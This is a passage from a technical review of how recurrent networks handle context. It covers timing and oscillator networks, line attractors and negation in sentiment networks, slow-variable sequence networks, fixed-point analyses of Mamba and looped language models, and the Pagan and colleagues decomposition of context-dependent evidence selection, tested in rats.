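| 0.09 | 14° | 42 |
| 0.165 | 27° | 76 |
| Above 0.18 | Above 30° | Never |

The push opposes the motion along this part of the ring, so a small change in s changes the interval greatly. The timer fails at about s = 0.18, when the stable point moves past the threshold and the state comes to rest before reaching it. The stable points don't merge with the saddle until about s = 0.38. A network can therefore stop producing intervals well before a bifurcation, which may be one reason for the upper limit on the context input.

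The fixed points in the trained Cue-Set-Go networks moved less than they do here. Those networks could also slow down more, because each saddle was close to one of the stable points instead of halfway between them. The state therefore started near one stable point and covered most of the distance to the other.

Recordings from the dorsomedial frontal cortex fit this account of speed control. Beiran and colleagues compared monkeys' neural activity in two cued contexts, one with short intervals and one with long. A nearly constant direction separated the trajectories for the two contexts, and when the researchers removed that direction, the trajectories almost overlapped. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* proposes that the thalamus supplies the tonic input and compares this input to a knob that changes the tempo of music without changing the tune.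 The recordings support the shifted trajectories and the change of speed but do not show whether the cortex has the four fixed points.

### An oscillator with an adjustable frequency

In the sine-wave generator of Krause and colleagues, a single constant input sets the frequency of the output. Marraffa and colleagues analysed this 100-unit network with the slow-manifold method they also used for decisions and memory. At each constant input, they found an unstable fixed point with a pair of complex eigenvalues. States near this point spiral outward onto an attracting cycle, and states that start elsewhere reach the same cycle. The fixed point and the cycle lie on a two-dimensional surface, so the reduced model needs only two variables.

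When the target frequency was 1.9 Hz, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. A version of the reduced model with u as a variable matched the network's frequency to within about 0.1 Hz across inputs. The reduced model was less accurate at predicting the state at each moment, with a normalized error of about 0.5. A small difference in frequency could cause much of this error, because the two oscillations drift further out of phase on every cycle. A difference of 0.01 Hz puts them a tenth of a cycle apart after ten seconds.

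As u changes, the surface and the cycle deform smoothly and the fixed point inside the cycle persists. Marraffa and colleagues contrast this with their decision network, where fixed points disappear as the relevant evidence changes. A simple oscillator with radius r and angle θ has the same structure:

dr/dt = r(m − r²),  dθ/dt = ω.

If an input changes only ω, it changes the cycle's frequency but not its radius, √m. If an input lowers m, the cycle shrinks until it vanishes at m = 0 in a Hopf bifurcation, though its frequency is still ω just before it vanishes. The sine-wave generator behaves like the first case over the inputs that Marraffa and colleagues examined.

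An input can also control frequency through slow passage. Suppose the state moves around a loop according to

dθ/dt = ω − sin θ.

For ω above one, each turn takes 2π/√(ω² − 1), which is 3.6 time units at ω = 2 and 44 at ω = 1.01. When ω falls below one, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear on the loop and the oscillation stops. The memory loop described earlier would become an oscillator if an input removed its two fixed points. Just above the bifurcation at ω = 1, the state spends most of each turn near 90° and covers the rest quickly, so its motion is far from a sine wave. Changing speed evenly around the cycle would suit a network trained to produce sine waves better.

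The frequency may not keep changing smoothly as the input falls to zero. The fixed point inside the cycle could vanish somewhere between the lowest trained input and zero, as in Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network.

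## When the context is remembered instead of supplied

In most of the networks described so far, the context cue stayed on for as long as the network needed it. But when a network reads the phrase "not a good film" one word at a time, "not", which is a context cue for "good", is no longer in the input when "good" arrives. The network has to carry the effect of "not" in its own state.

Such a network computes each new state as

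h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)),

where x(t) is the present word. A tonic cue would be part of x(t), so it would change the rule that "good" applies to the state. Without one, "good" always applies the same rule, and any difference between "good" after "not" and "good" after "the" has to come from h(t−1). The landscape for each input never changes, and the context is a position within it.

A network can hold a remembered context or let it fade. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes trained networks that store a sequence of brief cues by moving between attractors. The first cue moves the state to one attractor, and the second moves it to another that represents both cues. In networks that process reviews, the effect of "not" fades, which suits a word that usually applies only to the next few words.

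### A line attractor for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to judge whether a review was positive or negative. They used three collections of reviews and four kinds of network, three of them gated.

They searched for fixed points with the input set to zero, which is very close to the average word input. They found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network, and in nearly all cases these formed a line attractor like the one for evidence under a tonic cue. Positive words pushed the state toward one end, negative words toward the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

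A disturbance that is multiplied by an eigenvalue λ at every word has a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| words. In the network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe in most detail, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over the average review length of about 175 words, the slowest mode retains 84 percent of a word's effect, while a mode with a time constant of 100 words retains only 17 percent.

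This mechanism adds up positive and negative words regardless of their order, so it would count "not bad" as negative. But the gated networks were about two percentage points more accurate on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses than a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores order. The 2019 study did not explain this advantage.

### A displacement that changes the next word

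Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for the missing mechanism in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They started with an artificial language where they knew the effect of every word. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2. The word "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the signs of the next four. They trained a network to keep a running total over random 50-word sequences.

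The network again developed a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, but the two modifiers moved it off the line. It stayed off for about as long as the modifier applied, which was one word for "extremely" and four for "not".

Two Jacobians describe what happens next. The one used so far, here called the recurrent Jacobian, determines how long a displacement lasts. The input Jacobian gives the effect of a small change in the input, and so how far each word would move the state from where it is now. In a nonlinear network, the input Jacobian depends on the state, so "good" can have a different effect when the state is off the line, even though the word and the weights are the same. A tonic cue similarly changes the effect of evidence by moving units to other operating points, but here the remembered displacement moves them.

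The input Jacobian at the displaced state predicted the effect of the next word with about 92 percent accuracy. "Extremely" depended on a single fast-fading mode of the recurrent Jacobian, and "not" depended on an oscillating pair of modes. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the relevant modes from the state, the modifier no longer affected the word "bad".

### "Not a good film", word by word

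A model with two variables shows how this works. Let x be the running total of sentiment and m the displacement away from the line. Each word has a value v, and n is 1 for "not" and 0 for every other word:

x(t) = x(t−1) + v(t) [1 − 2m(t−1)],
m(t) = 0.8 m(t−1) + n(t).

Without input, every state with m = 0 is a fixed point, so these states form a line attractor. The eigenvalues are 1 along the line and 0.8 away from it, so a displacement from the line decays with a time constant of about 4.5 words. The relevant part of the input Jacobian is the effect of v on x, 1 − 2m, which equals 1 on the line and −1 immediately after "not".

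| Word | Value v | Factor 1 − 2m when the word arrives | x afterward | m afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| good | 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.64 |
| film | 0 | −0.28 | −0.60 | 0.51 |

"Not" leaves the running total unchanged and affects only what "good" adds to it. "Good" would add −1 immediately after "not", almost nothing with three neutral words in between, and 0.66 with eight. If "good" comes before "not", it adds its usual +1.

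The reversal fades gradually here, but the artificial language required a full reversal for four words and then none. A pair of oscillating modes can approximate that pattern better than a single decaying mode, which may be why the trained network used a pair for "not".

### Modifier words in real reviews

Modifiers aren't labeled in real reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the 10,000 most common words on their best network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network trained on Yelp reviews. They started the network at a point on the line attractor, gave it one word, and measured how much the input Jacobian changed. Most words changed it very little. The words that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two" and "worst".

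They then calculated how each modifier changed the effect of 100 positive and 100 negative words on the output. "The" made almost no difference. "Extremely" strengthened the effect of both kinds of word. "Not" made positive words less positive, or even negative, and shifted negative words in the positive direction.

A plane at right angles to the line attractor accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance in the displacements caused by modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo call this plane the modifier subspace. Negators lay in one part of it and intensifiers in another. On average, displacements decayed with a time constant of 2.6 words along one direction in the plane and 4.3 along the other. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that modifiers act for tens of words, but this seems too long, because even with a time constant of 4.3 words, only about a tenth of the effect remains after ten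 words and a hundredth after twenty.

The faster direction strongly changed the effect of the word "stars", but the slower one did not. This fits phrases such as "zero stars" and "five stars", where the modifier comes immediately before "stars".

The effect of a word w can then be written as

β₀(w) + a₁β₁(w) + a₂β₂(w) + …,

where β₀ is the word's usual effect, each a is the displacement along one modifier direction, and each further β is the change that this displacement causes. Three directions captured 98 percent of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers. The word model above is a special case in which a single displacement changes every word by the same factor.

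Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this description by adding fading modifiers to a bag-of-words classifier:

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| Bag of words with modifiers | 95.40% |
| Bag of words with modifiers and adjustments for the beginning and end of a review | 95.63% |
| GRU network | 95.84% |

Accounting for modifiers alone closed about 80 percent of the gap between the bag-of-words classifier and the GRU network, and the full version closed about 90 percent. The adjustment for the beginning of a review reflects another remembered context. Training had placed the network's starting state off the line, on the side of the intensifiers, so the first words of a review counted for more. Removing this displacement lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percent, or 68 reviews.

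These measurements of how modifiers change other words cover only the immediate effect on the output. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that the effect of a positive or negative word is strongest at first and takes about 50 words to settle to its lasting value. Measuring the change along the selection vector would show how much of a modifier's influence remains in the running total.

### What removing the modifier subspace costs

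To test whether the network needs the modifier subspace, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took three modifier directions and removed the state's component along them after every word. The network still added up positive and negative words, but it responded to "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" much as it did to "awesome".

Removing the subspace lowered accuracy on the test reviews by about 4 percent, as much as shuffling the words of each review did. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The network therefore needs the original subspace to use word order, but it can classify most reviews correctly without word order because they contain enough plainly positive or negative words.

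A loss of 4 percent leaves the network slightly less accurate than the bag-of-words classifier. This is not surprising, since the network's response to each word was trained with modifiers also working.

Two other kinds of gated network handled modifiers similarly. The plain recurrent network had no clear modifier subspace and scored 92.96 percent, below the bag-of-words classifier. Plain networks could in principle use the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that they are harder to train.

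### Slow variables as parameters

If a remembered context changes slowly enough, it can act like a tonic cue for the rest of the network. When the state has a fast part x and a slow part y, one can hold y constant, find the fixed points of x, and repeat for other values of y. This treats y as a parameter, and the dynamics of x can bifurcate as y changes. *Biophysically inspired mean-field model of neuronal populations driven by ion-exchange mechanisms* applies this method to a model of brain activity in which potassium concentrations are the slow variables.

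The single self-exciting unit with w = 2 becomes an example if a slow variable s opposes it:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x − s),
τₛ ds/dt = −s + 1.5x.

Here s acts as a negative input. As calculated earlier, the upper attractor vanishes when s rises above 0.533, and the lower one vanishes when s falls below −0.533. While x is near the upper attractor, s rises toward 1.5x, which is above the critical value, so the upper attractor eventually vanishes and x drops to the lower one. Then s falls until the lower attractor vanishes, and the cycle repeats. If τₛ is 100, s takes about 83 time units to move from one critical value to the other.

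The full two-variable system has only one fixed point, at (0, 0), and it is unstable for any τₛ above 1. A fixed-point search that includes s would miss the two attractors that shape the motion, because they exist only while s is held constant. The bifurcations occur only in the fast part, as s changes, because the full system's weights and outside input never change.

### A network that moves itself to the next pattern

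In *Multiple-timescale Neural Networks*, Kurikawa and Kaneko (2020) built a network of 100 fast and 100 slow units that learned to produce patterns of activity in a fixed order. The slow units, whose time constant was 100 times as long, followed the fast units' activity and sent signals back to them. A constant input indicated which sequence to produce, and learning changed only the connections among the fast units.

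After learning three patterns, the network went through them in order, over and over, without any change in its input. To find out why, Kurikawa and Kaneko recorded the slow units every five time units and held them at each recorded value in turn. They then ran the fast units from several starting states to see where they settled. Apart from attractors with very small basins, they found this sequence:

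| Time | Fixed points of the fast units | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | Only pattern 1 is stable | It stays at pattern 1 |
| 225 to 290 | Pattern 2 appears and its basin grows, while the basin of pattern 1 shrinks | It stays at pattern 1 |
| 290 | Pattern 1 becomes unstable | It moves to pattern 2 |
| 295 to 375 | Patterns 2 and 3 coexist, then the basin of pattern 2 shrinks and vanishes | It stays at pattern 2 |
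| 375 | Pattern 2 is no longer an attractor | It moves to pattern 3 |
| 460 | Pattern 3 gives way to pattern 1 in the same way | It returns to pattern 1 |

The slow units stabilise the next pattern before they destabilise the present one, so the state has a specific pattern to move to when it leaves the present one. Kurikawa and Kaneko contrast this with models in which a slow variable only destabilises the present pattern and another mechanism must select the next.

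Failed networks support this explanation. When the connections changed ten times faster than the slow units during learning, patterns 1 and 2 never coexisted, and the network skipped from pattern 1 to pattern 3. When the connections changed ten times more slowly than the slow units, only the last pattern remained stable, so the network never left it.

The method finds only attractors, so it can't identify the type of bifurcation. A saddle-node bifurcation is the most likely way for these attractors to disappear, but confirming it would require tracking the unstable fixed points as well.

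The slow units also let the network remember context. In the sequence A, B, C, D, B, E, pattern B must lead to C the first time and to E the second. The fast units were in nearly the same state just before C and just before E, but the slow units were in different states, which made different patterns stable. In the later published version of the study, *Multiple-Timescale Neural Networks* (Kurikawa and Kaneko, 2021), networks could use up to three earlier patterns as context, but almost always failed when they needed four. Another task combined remembered context with a tonic cue, and only 14 percent of networks learned to produce A, B, C under one constant input and C, B, A under another.

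### How slow is slow enough

The description is valid if the fast units settle before the slow ones noticeably change the landscape. As with tonic inputs, the slowest eigenvalue near the fixed point sets the settling time, so the condition always fails near a saddle-node bifurcation.

In the one-unit example with τₛ = 100, a standard approximation predicts that x jumps about 15 time units after its attractor vanishes. By then, s is about 0.08 past its critical value. The delay grows with the cube root of τₛ, while the time between jumps grows roughly in proportion to τₛ, so the delay matters less when s is slower. If τₛ is below 1, the description fails completely because the point (0, 0) is stable, although it is unstable when s is held constant.

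Kurikawa and Kaneko found that their networks learned less reliably when the slow units were only ten times slower than the fast ones. They acknowledge that time scales in different areas of the cortex differ by even less. They suggest that the wide range of time constants among individual neurons might compensate, but they did not test this.

A network can also meet the condition without slow units if the rest of it settles very quickly. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) found that the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier, had one attracting fixed point when the image and the network's memory of earlier steps were held constant. The fixed point moved as the memory changed, and the network's state followed about one step behind. On average, the state was 5.9 units from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

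The sentiment network does not meet the condition, because a modifier's effect fades over a few words and each new word changes the input. The running total therefore has no time to settle while the modifier's effect stays constant.

### Current language models

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 applies this kind of analysis to the word-by-word dynamics of current language models. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extends it to recurrent classifiers that identify what a user wants from a written request, but not to general language models. The paper builds on earlier findings that the attractor for N categories is a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three.

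Most large language models are transformers, which can access all the earlier words directly instead of compressing them into a fixed-size state. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a review of about 200 papers, treats the whole preceding text as the state during generation. Because this state grows with every word, it never returns to an earlier value. A model that keeps repeating a phrase is therefore in an attractor only with respect to its most recent words.

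State-space models such as Mamba are closer to the networks in this section because they do carry a state of fixed size from word to word. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, write out the update for each channel of a Mamba layer. In simplified form, it is

h(t) = exp(−aΔ(x)) h(t−1) + B(x),

where x is the layer's present input, a is a positive constant, and Δ(x) is always positive. The factor in front of h(t−1) therefore lies between zero and one. For a constant input, the layer has exactly one fixed point,

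h* = B(x)/(1 − exp(−aΔ(x))),

and it is always stable. Each layer passes its output only to later layers, so if the model receives the same word repeatedly, the layers settle one after another. A stack of such layers thus has one attractor for each constant input, and no input can change that number. The argument no longer applies when the model generates text, because each word it produces becomes its next input.

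Such a model can still remember context as a position that fades. In the equations of Nguyen and colleagues, an earlier word's contribution to a layer's output depends on the product of that word and the present one, multiplied by a factor that decays over the words between them. The earlier word can therefore change the present word's effect, much as a displacement does in the sentiment network. This could let "not" alter the response to "good", but the equations alone cannot show whether trained Mamba models handle negation this way.

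Other studies of Mamba focus on how long it retains information. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) reports eigenvalues between zero and one across all 48 layers of a model. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) finds that some layers forget much faster than others, and *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) finds many slow modes in a block of a 370-million-parameter model. A slow layer could act as a parameter for a faster layer above it, but it could only move the faster layer's single fixed point and change how quickly the state approaches that point.

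Researchers have found fixed points more directly in looped language models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to the same text. The text stays constant, so it acts as a tonic input rather than a remembered one. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes some states that reach fixed points, some that circle, and some that keep drifting. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) finds that words in the same text settle after different numbers of repetitions, and that this number is only weakly related to a word's position. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes models that refine their state until it is close to a fixed point, rather than for a set number of repetitions.

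## Changing the input or changing the dynamics: rival solutions to one task

In the sentiment network, "not" changed how far the word "good" moved the state. In the network of Mante and colleagues, the context cue changed how the recurrent connections processed the evidence afterward. Either change can make evidence count in one context and not in another, but a change in the recurrent dynamics has to happen in the brain area that forms the decision, while a change in the input could happen earlier, in sensory areas or on the pathways from them. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) derived a way to divide a network's context dependence between these two kinds of change and tested part of it on rats.

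### Three components

For one stream of evidence, let i be the push that a pulse gives the state. Let s be the selection vector, so that s·i is the pulse's lasting effect on the position along the line. Both vectors can differ between the context where the evidence is relevant and the one where it is irrelevant. Write each vector as its average over the two contexts plus or minus half the difference, so that s_rel = s̄ + Δs/2 and s_irr = s̄ − Δs/2. Most terms then cancel, which leaves

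s_rel·i_rel − s_irr·i_irr = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

The first term is input modulation and the second is selection vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues also split Δi into a part parallel to the line and a part at right angles to it, which gives three components:

- direct input modulation, s̄·Δi∥
- indirect input modulation, s̄·Δi⊥
- selection vector modulation, Δs·ī

In a simple example, a network has a position x along the line and a displacement y that decays at a rate of one. When the evidence is relevant, dx/dt = y and a pulse adds (1, 3) to (x, y). When it is irrelevant, dx/dt = 0 and the pulse adds (0, 1). The selection vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the lasting effects are 4 and 0. The averages are s̄ = (1, ½) and ī = (½, 2), and the differences are Δs = (0, 1) and Δi = (1, 2). The direct component is 1, the indirect component is ½ × 2 = 1, and selection vector modulation is 1 × 2 =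 2.

The components appear at different times after the pulse:

| Time after the pulse | Direct | Indirect | Selection vector | Difference in x between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Long after | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Only the direct component has an immediate effect, because it is a difference in the initial push along the line. An indirect change pushes the state off the line by a different amount in each context, which affects x only as the state relaxes. The effect of selection vector modulation also starts from zero, because it is a difference in the relaxation itself.

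Pagan and colleagues plot the three shares, here 25, 25 and 50 percent, as a point in a triangle with one pure mechanism at each corner. A share can be negative, for example if relevant evidence first pushes x the wrong way. The point then falls outside the triangle.

The shares depend partly on a convention, because when both vectors change, some of the effect can't be attributed to either change alone. If we start from the irrelevant context and change the input first, the effect of a pulse rises from 0 to 1, and changing the dynamics then adds the other 3. If we change the dynamics first, they add 1 and the input adds 3. The formula averages the two orders and gives 2 to each.

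### The choice of coordinates

The shares also depend on the coordinates used to describe the state. Mante and colleagues used each unit's summed input. In those coordinates, the evidence always pushes the state along the same column of B, so Δi is zero and the formula gives 100 percent selection vector modulation for every network of this design. Pagan and colleagues point out that this choice made input modulation impossible to observe.

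They instead describe the state by the units' outputs, or firing rates. A small change in a unit's summed input changes its output in proportion to its gain, so the push from a pulse becomes D b, where D is the matrix of gains and b is the column of B. The cue changes D, and therefore the push. If l is the selection vector in firing-rate coordinates, D l is the selection vector in summed-input coordinates. The lasting effect is l·(D b) in firing-rate coordinates and (D l)·b in summed-input coordinates, which is the same number with the gain included in a different factor.

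In a rank-one network, the choice of coordinates completely reverses the classification. In firing-rate coordinates, the selection vector is a multiple of n and does not change with the cue, so all the context dependence comes from the input. In summed-input coordinates, the same network relies only on selection vector modulation. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the first result in trained rank-one networks, using firing rates.

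The choice is not arbitrary in an experiment, because electrodes record firing rates. The table above therefore shows how soon a difference should appear in the recordings. But "the input changed" can mean merely that neurons within the decision area responded with a different gain, even if the signal arriving from elsewhere was the same.

### Pulses of sound in rats

Pagan and colleagues trained rats on an auditory version of the task. On each trial, a rat heard tones for 1.3 seconds, at an average rate of 40 per second. Each tone lasted 5 milliseconds, came from the left or right speaker, and had a low or high frequency. In the location context, the rat had to turn toward the side that had played more tones. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if more tones were high and left if more were low. The context cue ended before the tones began, so the rat had to remember it, although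 the context stayed the same for at least 30 trials in a row.

The tones came at random but known times, so regression could estimate how activity changed after a single tone. The researchers recorded 3,285 neurons in the frontal orienting fields of five rats and 210 in the medial prefrontal cortex of two others. The animals need the frontal orienting fields to perform accurately.

While the tones played, activity related to the coming choice moved along a nearly straight line, the choice axis. The axes for the two contexts were on average 1.6 degrees apart, and in six of the seven rats the angle was no larger than expected by chance. The split between direct and indirect modulation assumes that the two contexts share this axis. If the axis rotated between contexts, as another group found in monkey parietal cortex, the formula would need a fourth component.

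The small angle is also evidence against some simple networks. In the two-population network from the low-rank section, each cue nearly silences one population, so the line near the undecided state turns by about 85 degrees between contexts in firing-rate coordinates.

Pagan and colleagues projected the response to a tone onto the choice axis, subtracted the response in the irrelevant context from the response in the relevant one, and measured the slope of the difference over time. A flat difference indicates direct modulation, and a rising one indicates some mixture of the other two components. The slopes varied widely between rats. Even within one rat, the slope for location did not predict the slope for frequency.

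Some of this variation could be noise, since four of the rats contributed only 54 to 112 neurons each. The rats' behaviour provides an independent check. In the worked example, the effect of a pulse differs between contexts by 4 if the pulse comes long before the choice, but by only 1 if it comes just before, because the slower components have had no time to develop. A rat whose neural difference rises slowly should therefore be worse at separating relevant from irrelevant tones near the end of a trial.

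The researchers tested this by estimating the neural slope from tones in the first half of each trial and the behavioural slope from tones in the second half. The two slopes had a correlation of −0.73 across 14 values, two from each of seven rats. Noise in the recordings would not produce this relationship. It is good evidence that the rats really differed in how quickly they selected evidence, though 14 values are too few to measure the strength of the link precisely.

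The experiment could not separate indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, because both grow gradually from zero. It therefore leaves open whether the input or the recurrent dynamics changed. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also look like direct modulation, because the neural analysis used 20-millisecond steps.

### One corner of the triangle

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 tanh units, each from different random weights, to find out which solutions training tends to produce. Most of the networks lay near the corner for selection vector modulation, even in firing-rate coordinates. Mante and colleagues' conclusion therefore held for networks of this kind, although their own analysis could not have produced any other result.

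The researchers then built networks elsewhere in the triangle by giving trained networks new input weights. Once the gains and selection vectors in both contexts are known, each component is a linear function of the weights that carry the evidence into the network, so one can look for weights that make two components zero and the third large while giving irrelevant evidence no lasting effect. A network of 100 units has more than enough input weights to meet these conditions. The resulting networks performed the task, and wherever a network lay in the triangle, its average trajectories resembled those of rats and monkeys. Irrelevant evidence remained visible in the activity, even in networks that relied entirely on input modulation.

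With the evidence off, the fixed points depend on the recurrent weights, the biases and the cue, all of which the new networks inherited from the trained network they were built from. These networks therefore share the trained network's line attractor in each context, with the same eigenvalues and selection vectors, yet networks in this group can select evidence by any of the three mechanisms. Finding the fixed points between pulses would not reveal which mechanism a network uses.

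Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the bias in training. They built a rank-three network in which each stream of evidence first drives an intermediate variable (y in the worked example), which then drives the decision variable. A cue can change the link from the evidence to the intermediate variable (input modulation) or the link from the intermediate variable to the decision variable (selection vector modulation). A rank-one network has no intermediate variable, so a cue can only change how the evidence enters.

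Each additional intermediate variable adds links that don't start at the input, so networks with higher-dimensional weights have more ways to modulate the selection vector. Zhang and colleagues measured the effective dimension of the recurrent weights as the sum of their squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Across 3,892 networks trained without a rank limit, effective dimension had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the share of selection vector modulation.

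The random weights that Pagan and colleagues started from have an effective dimension of about 25 for 100 units, which may be why their networks ended near one corner. If so, the preference comes partly from the starting weights, not entirely from the task. Training many networks from low-dimensional starting weights and seeing where they fall in the triangle would test this.

### Different mechanisms with identical activity

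Zhang and colleagues also looked for a sign of selection vector modulation in neural activity. In networks with low-dimensional weights, most units either responded briefly to a pulse or accumulated its effect. Networks with high-dimensional weights also had units whose response peaked in between, as expected of intermediate variables. The share of variance in these extra patterns had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation.

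However, they showed that this index can fail. Adding activity unrelated to the task disrupts the index, and brains probably contain much more such activity than trained networks do. They also built two networks with the same activity but different mechanisms.

A three-variable example shows how this is possible. Let x be the position along the line, and let y and z be displacements that decay at a rate of one. In both networks, a pulse pushes the state one unit along y if the pulse is relevant and one unit along z if it is irrelevant.

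| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt in the relevant context | y | y + z |
| dx/dt in the irrelevant context | y | 0 |
| Lasting effect of a relevant pulse | 1 | 1 |
| Lasting effect of an irrelevant pulse | 0 | 0 |
| Input modulation | 1 | 0 |
| Selection vector modulation | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of an artificial push along z in the relevant context | 0 | 1 |

Every variable follows the same course in both networks on every trial of the task, so no recording of normal activity could distinguish them, however many neurons it included. Network A has the same dynamics in both contexts and relies entirely on the change in input. In network B the input changes just as much, but according to the formula the whole effect comes from the selection vector. The networks would behave differently only if their activity were pushed in a way that never happens during the task, such as along z in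 the relevant context.

### Two models of the same monkey recordings

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues similarly could not determine from the recordings of Mante and colleagues whether context changes the inputs or the dynamics. They fitted linear models in which a few hidden variables followed fixed rules within each context and received motion and colour inputs. One model could change its recurrent dynamics between contexts but not its input directions, while another could change its inputs but not its dynamics. Both predicted held-out conditions about equally well, and a model that could change both did no better. A model that could change only its starting state did much worse, so explaining the recordings requires some change in inputs or dynamics.

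The second model needed only modest changes in input between contexts. Its motion input was on average 38 percent weaker when motion was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the reduction for colour was 22 percent. The inputs also changed direction somewhat. Attention has effects of similar size in some sensory areas, so the model is biologically plausible. Irrelevant evidence still reached the prefrontal cortex, but this shows only that a filter did not remove it completely.

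The strength of a signal is a poor guide to its effect. Pagan and colleagues give an example in which the weaker signal has the larger effect, in response to claims that a weaker signal in the irrelevant context proves early filtering. Studies still differ on how much filtering happens before evidence reaches decision areas.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues then fitted both models to simulated activity from a trained network whose evidence inputs did not change with context. The two models again fitted equally well, so a good fit by the model with changing inputs is not evidence that the inputs change. However, the model with changing inputs needed an unusually large number of hidden variables and very strong temporary amplification to match the simulation. The researchers found neither of these features in either model of the monkey recordings.

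They propose to distinguish the models by disturbing the cortex itself. In simulations, they briefly pushed the activity at the start of the evidence period, along directions in which the recorded activity varied most. The disturbance grew before it decayed in the model with changing dynamics, but only decayed in the model with fixed dynamics. Briefly removing the motion or colour evidence would be much easier in an experiment, but it produced only subtle differences between the models.

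The fits also showed differences between the cortex and the trained network. In one monkey's recordings, relevant evidence first affected rotating patterns of activity that decayed quickly, and later moved to patterns that decayed more slowly. The trained network had no such sequence, and a smaller share of its patterns decayed slowly. In the other monkey, the sequence was weak or absent, and the animal seemed to accumulate motion evidence in both contexts.

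### Integration without slow points

All the networks in the triangle have a line attractor, since the selection vector is defined by the slow direction along it. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) asked whether networks could do the task another way. They first trained 40 ordinary networks of 128 tanh units, with four scales of starting weights and ten random starts for each scale. All 40 developed a line attractor for each context.

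They then trained a new network on the same task with an added penalty that grew with how accurately a linear formula could predict one ordinary network's activity from the new network's. The penalty ignored activity that affects the output, because that activity has to be similar in all networks that solve the task. The direction of the prediction matters because, if the penalty had measured how well the ordinary network predicted the new one, the new network could have reduced it by keeping the usual solution and adding irrelevant activity. They penalised a further network for resembling either of the first two.

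The penalised networks oscillated. Their states spiralled away from unstable fixed points and did not move along a row of slow points as evidence arrived. The two contexts differed more in the shape of the trajectories than in where the trajectories lay. The networks still kept a running total of the relevant evidence. With the same method, Qian and Pehlevan obtained networks that stored three bits without stable fixed points and others that remembered an angle without a ring attractor.

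A network could hold its total steady in one direction while the rest of its activity kept rotating, and a fixed-point search would find no slow points along the trajectory. If the rotation were simply added to an ordinary integrator, the unstable fixed points at the centre of the rotation would still have an eigenvalue near zero. Qian and Pehlevan did not find such eigenvalues, so their networks are probably not line attractors with rotation simply added. Linearising around the trajectory instead of the fixed points would show whether the total still has its own slow direction.

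The ordinary networks were usually more accurate under the training conditions. One penalised network did moderately better at integration when the evidence was very noisy, and it remained accurate on longer trials. But there were only two penalised networks for each task, so these results show what can happen, not how often it does.

Recordings from rats and monkeys give some reason to prefer the ordinary solution. In both species, activity along fixed directions indicates the strength of each kind of evidence, as it does in the ordinary networks. This readout was much less reliable in the first penalised network, especially for irrelevant evidence. Qian and Pehlevan accept that their solutions may be unrealistic, but argue that researchers need unrealistic solutions to learn why the simple ones match biology.

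### From one network to others, and to brains

A landscape found in one trained network is a good guide to what similar training will produce on the same task. The 40 ordinary networks all developed line attractors, as did the well-trained networks of Pagan and colleagues. But networks that share a type of unit, a range of starting weights and a training method also share the biases of that setup. Training a thousand of them measures those biases more precisely but does not show that the task requires the resulting landscape. The penalised networks show that context-dependent integration is possible without a row of slow points, and the networks with new input weights show that the same line attractors can support different selection mechanisms.

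A trained network shows that a mechanism can work and suggests what to look for in the brain. Similarity between the network's activity and neural recordings is weak evidence for that mechanism if rival networks show the same similarity, as they do for the average trajectories in this task. The pulse experiment is more informative because it tested a prediction on which the rivals differ, but its neural analysis followed each tone for only 0.65 seconds. The results would look much the same if the rats' neural activity drifted back along the choice axis over several seconds, as on the slow curve that Marraffa and colleagues describe. The rats' behaviour therefore supports a slow direction, but not necessarily a true line of fixed points.

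Differences between rats also limit what can be learned by averaging across them. If one rat separates the contexts immediately and another does so gradually, their average resembles a mixture that neither uses. Pooling neurons across animals does not solve this. One rat contributed 2,047 of the 3,495 recorded neurons, so the pooled activity mostly reflects that rat.

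## Inputs that change too fast for fixed points to be reached

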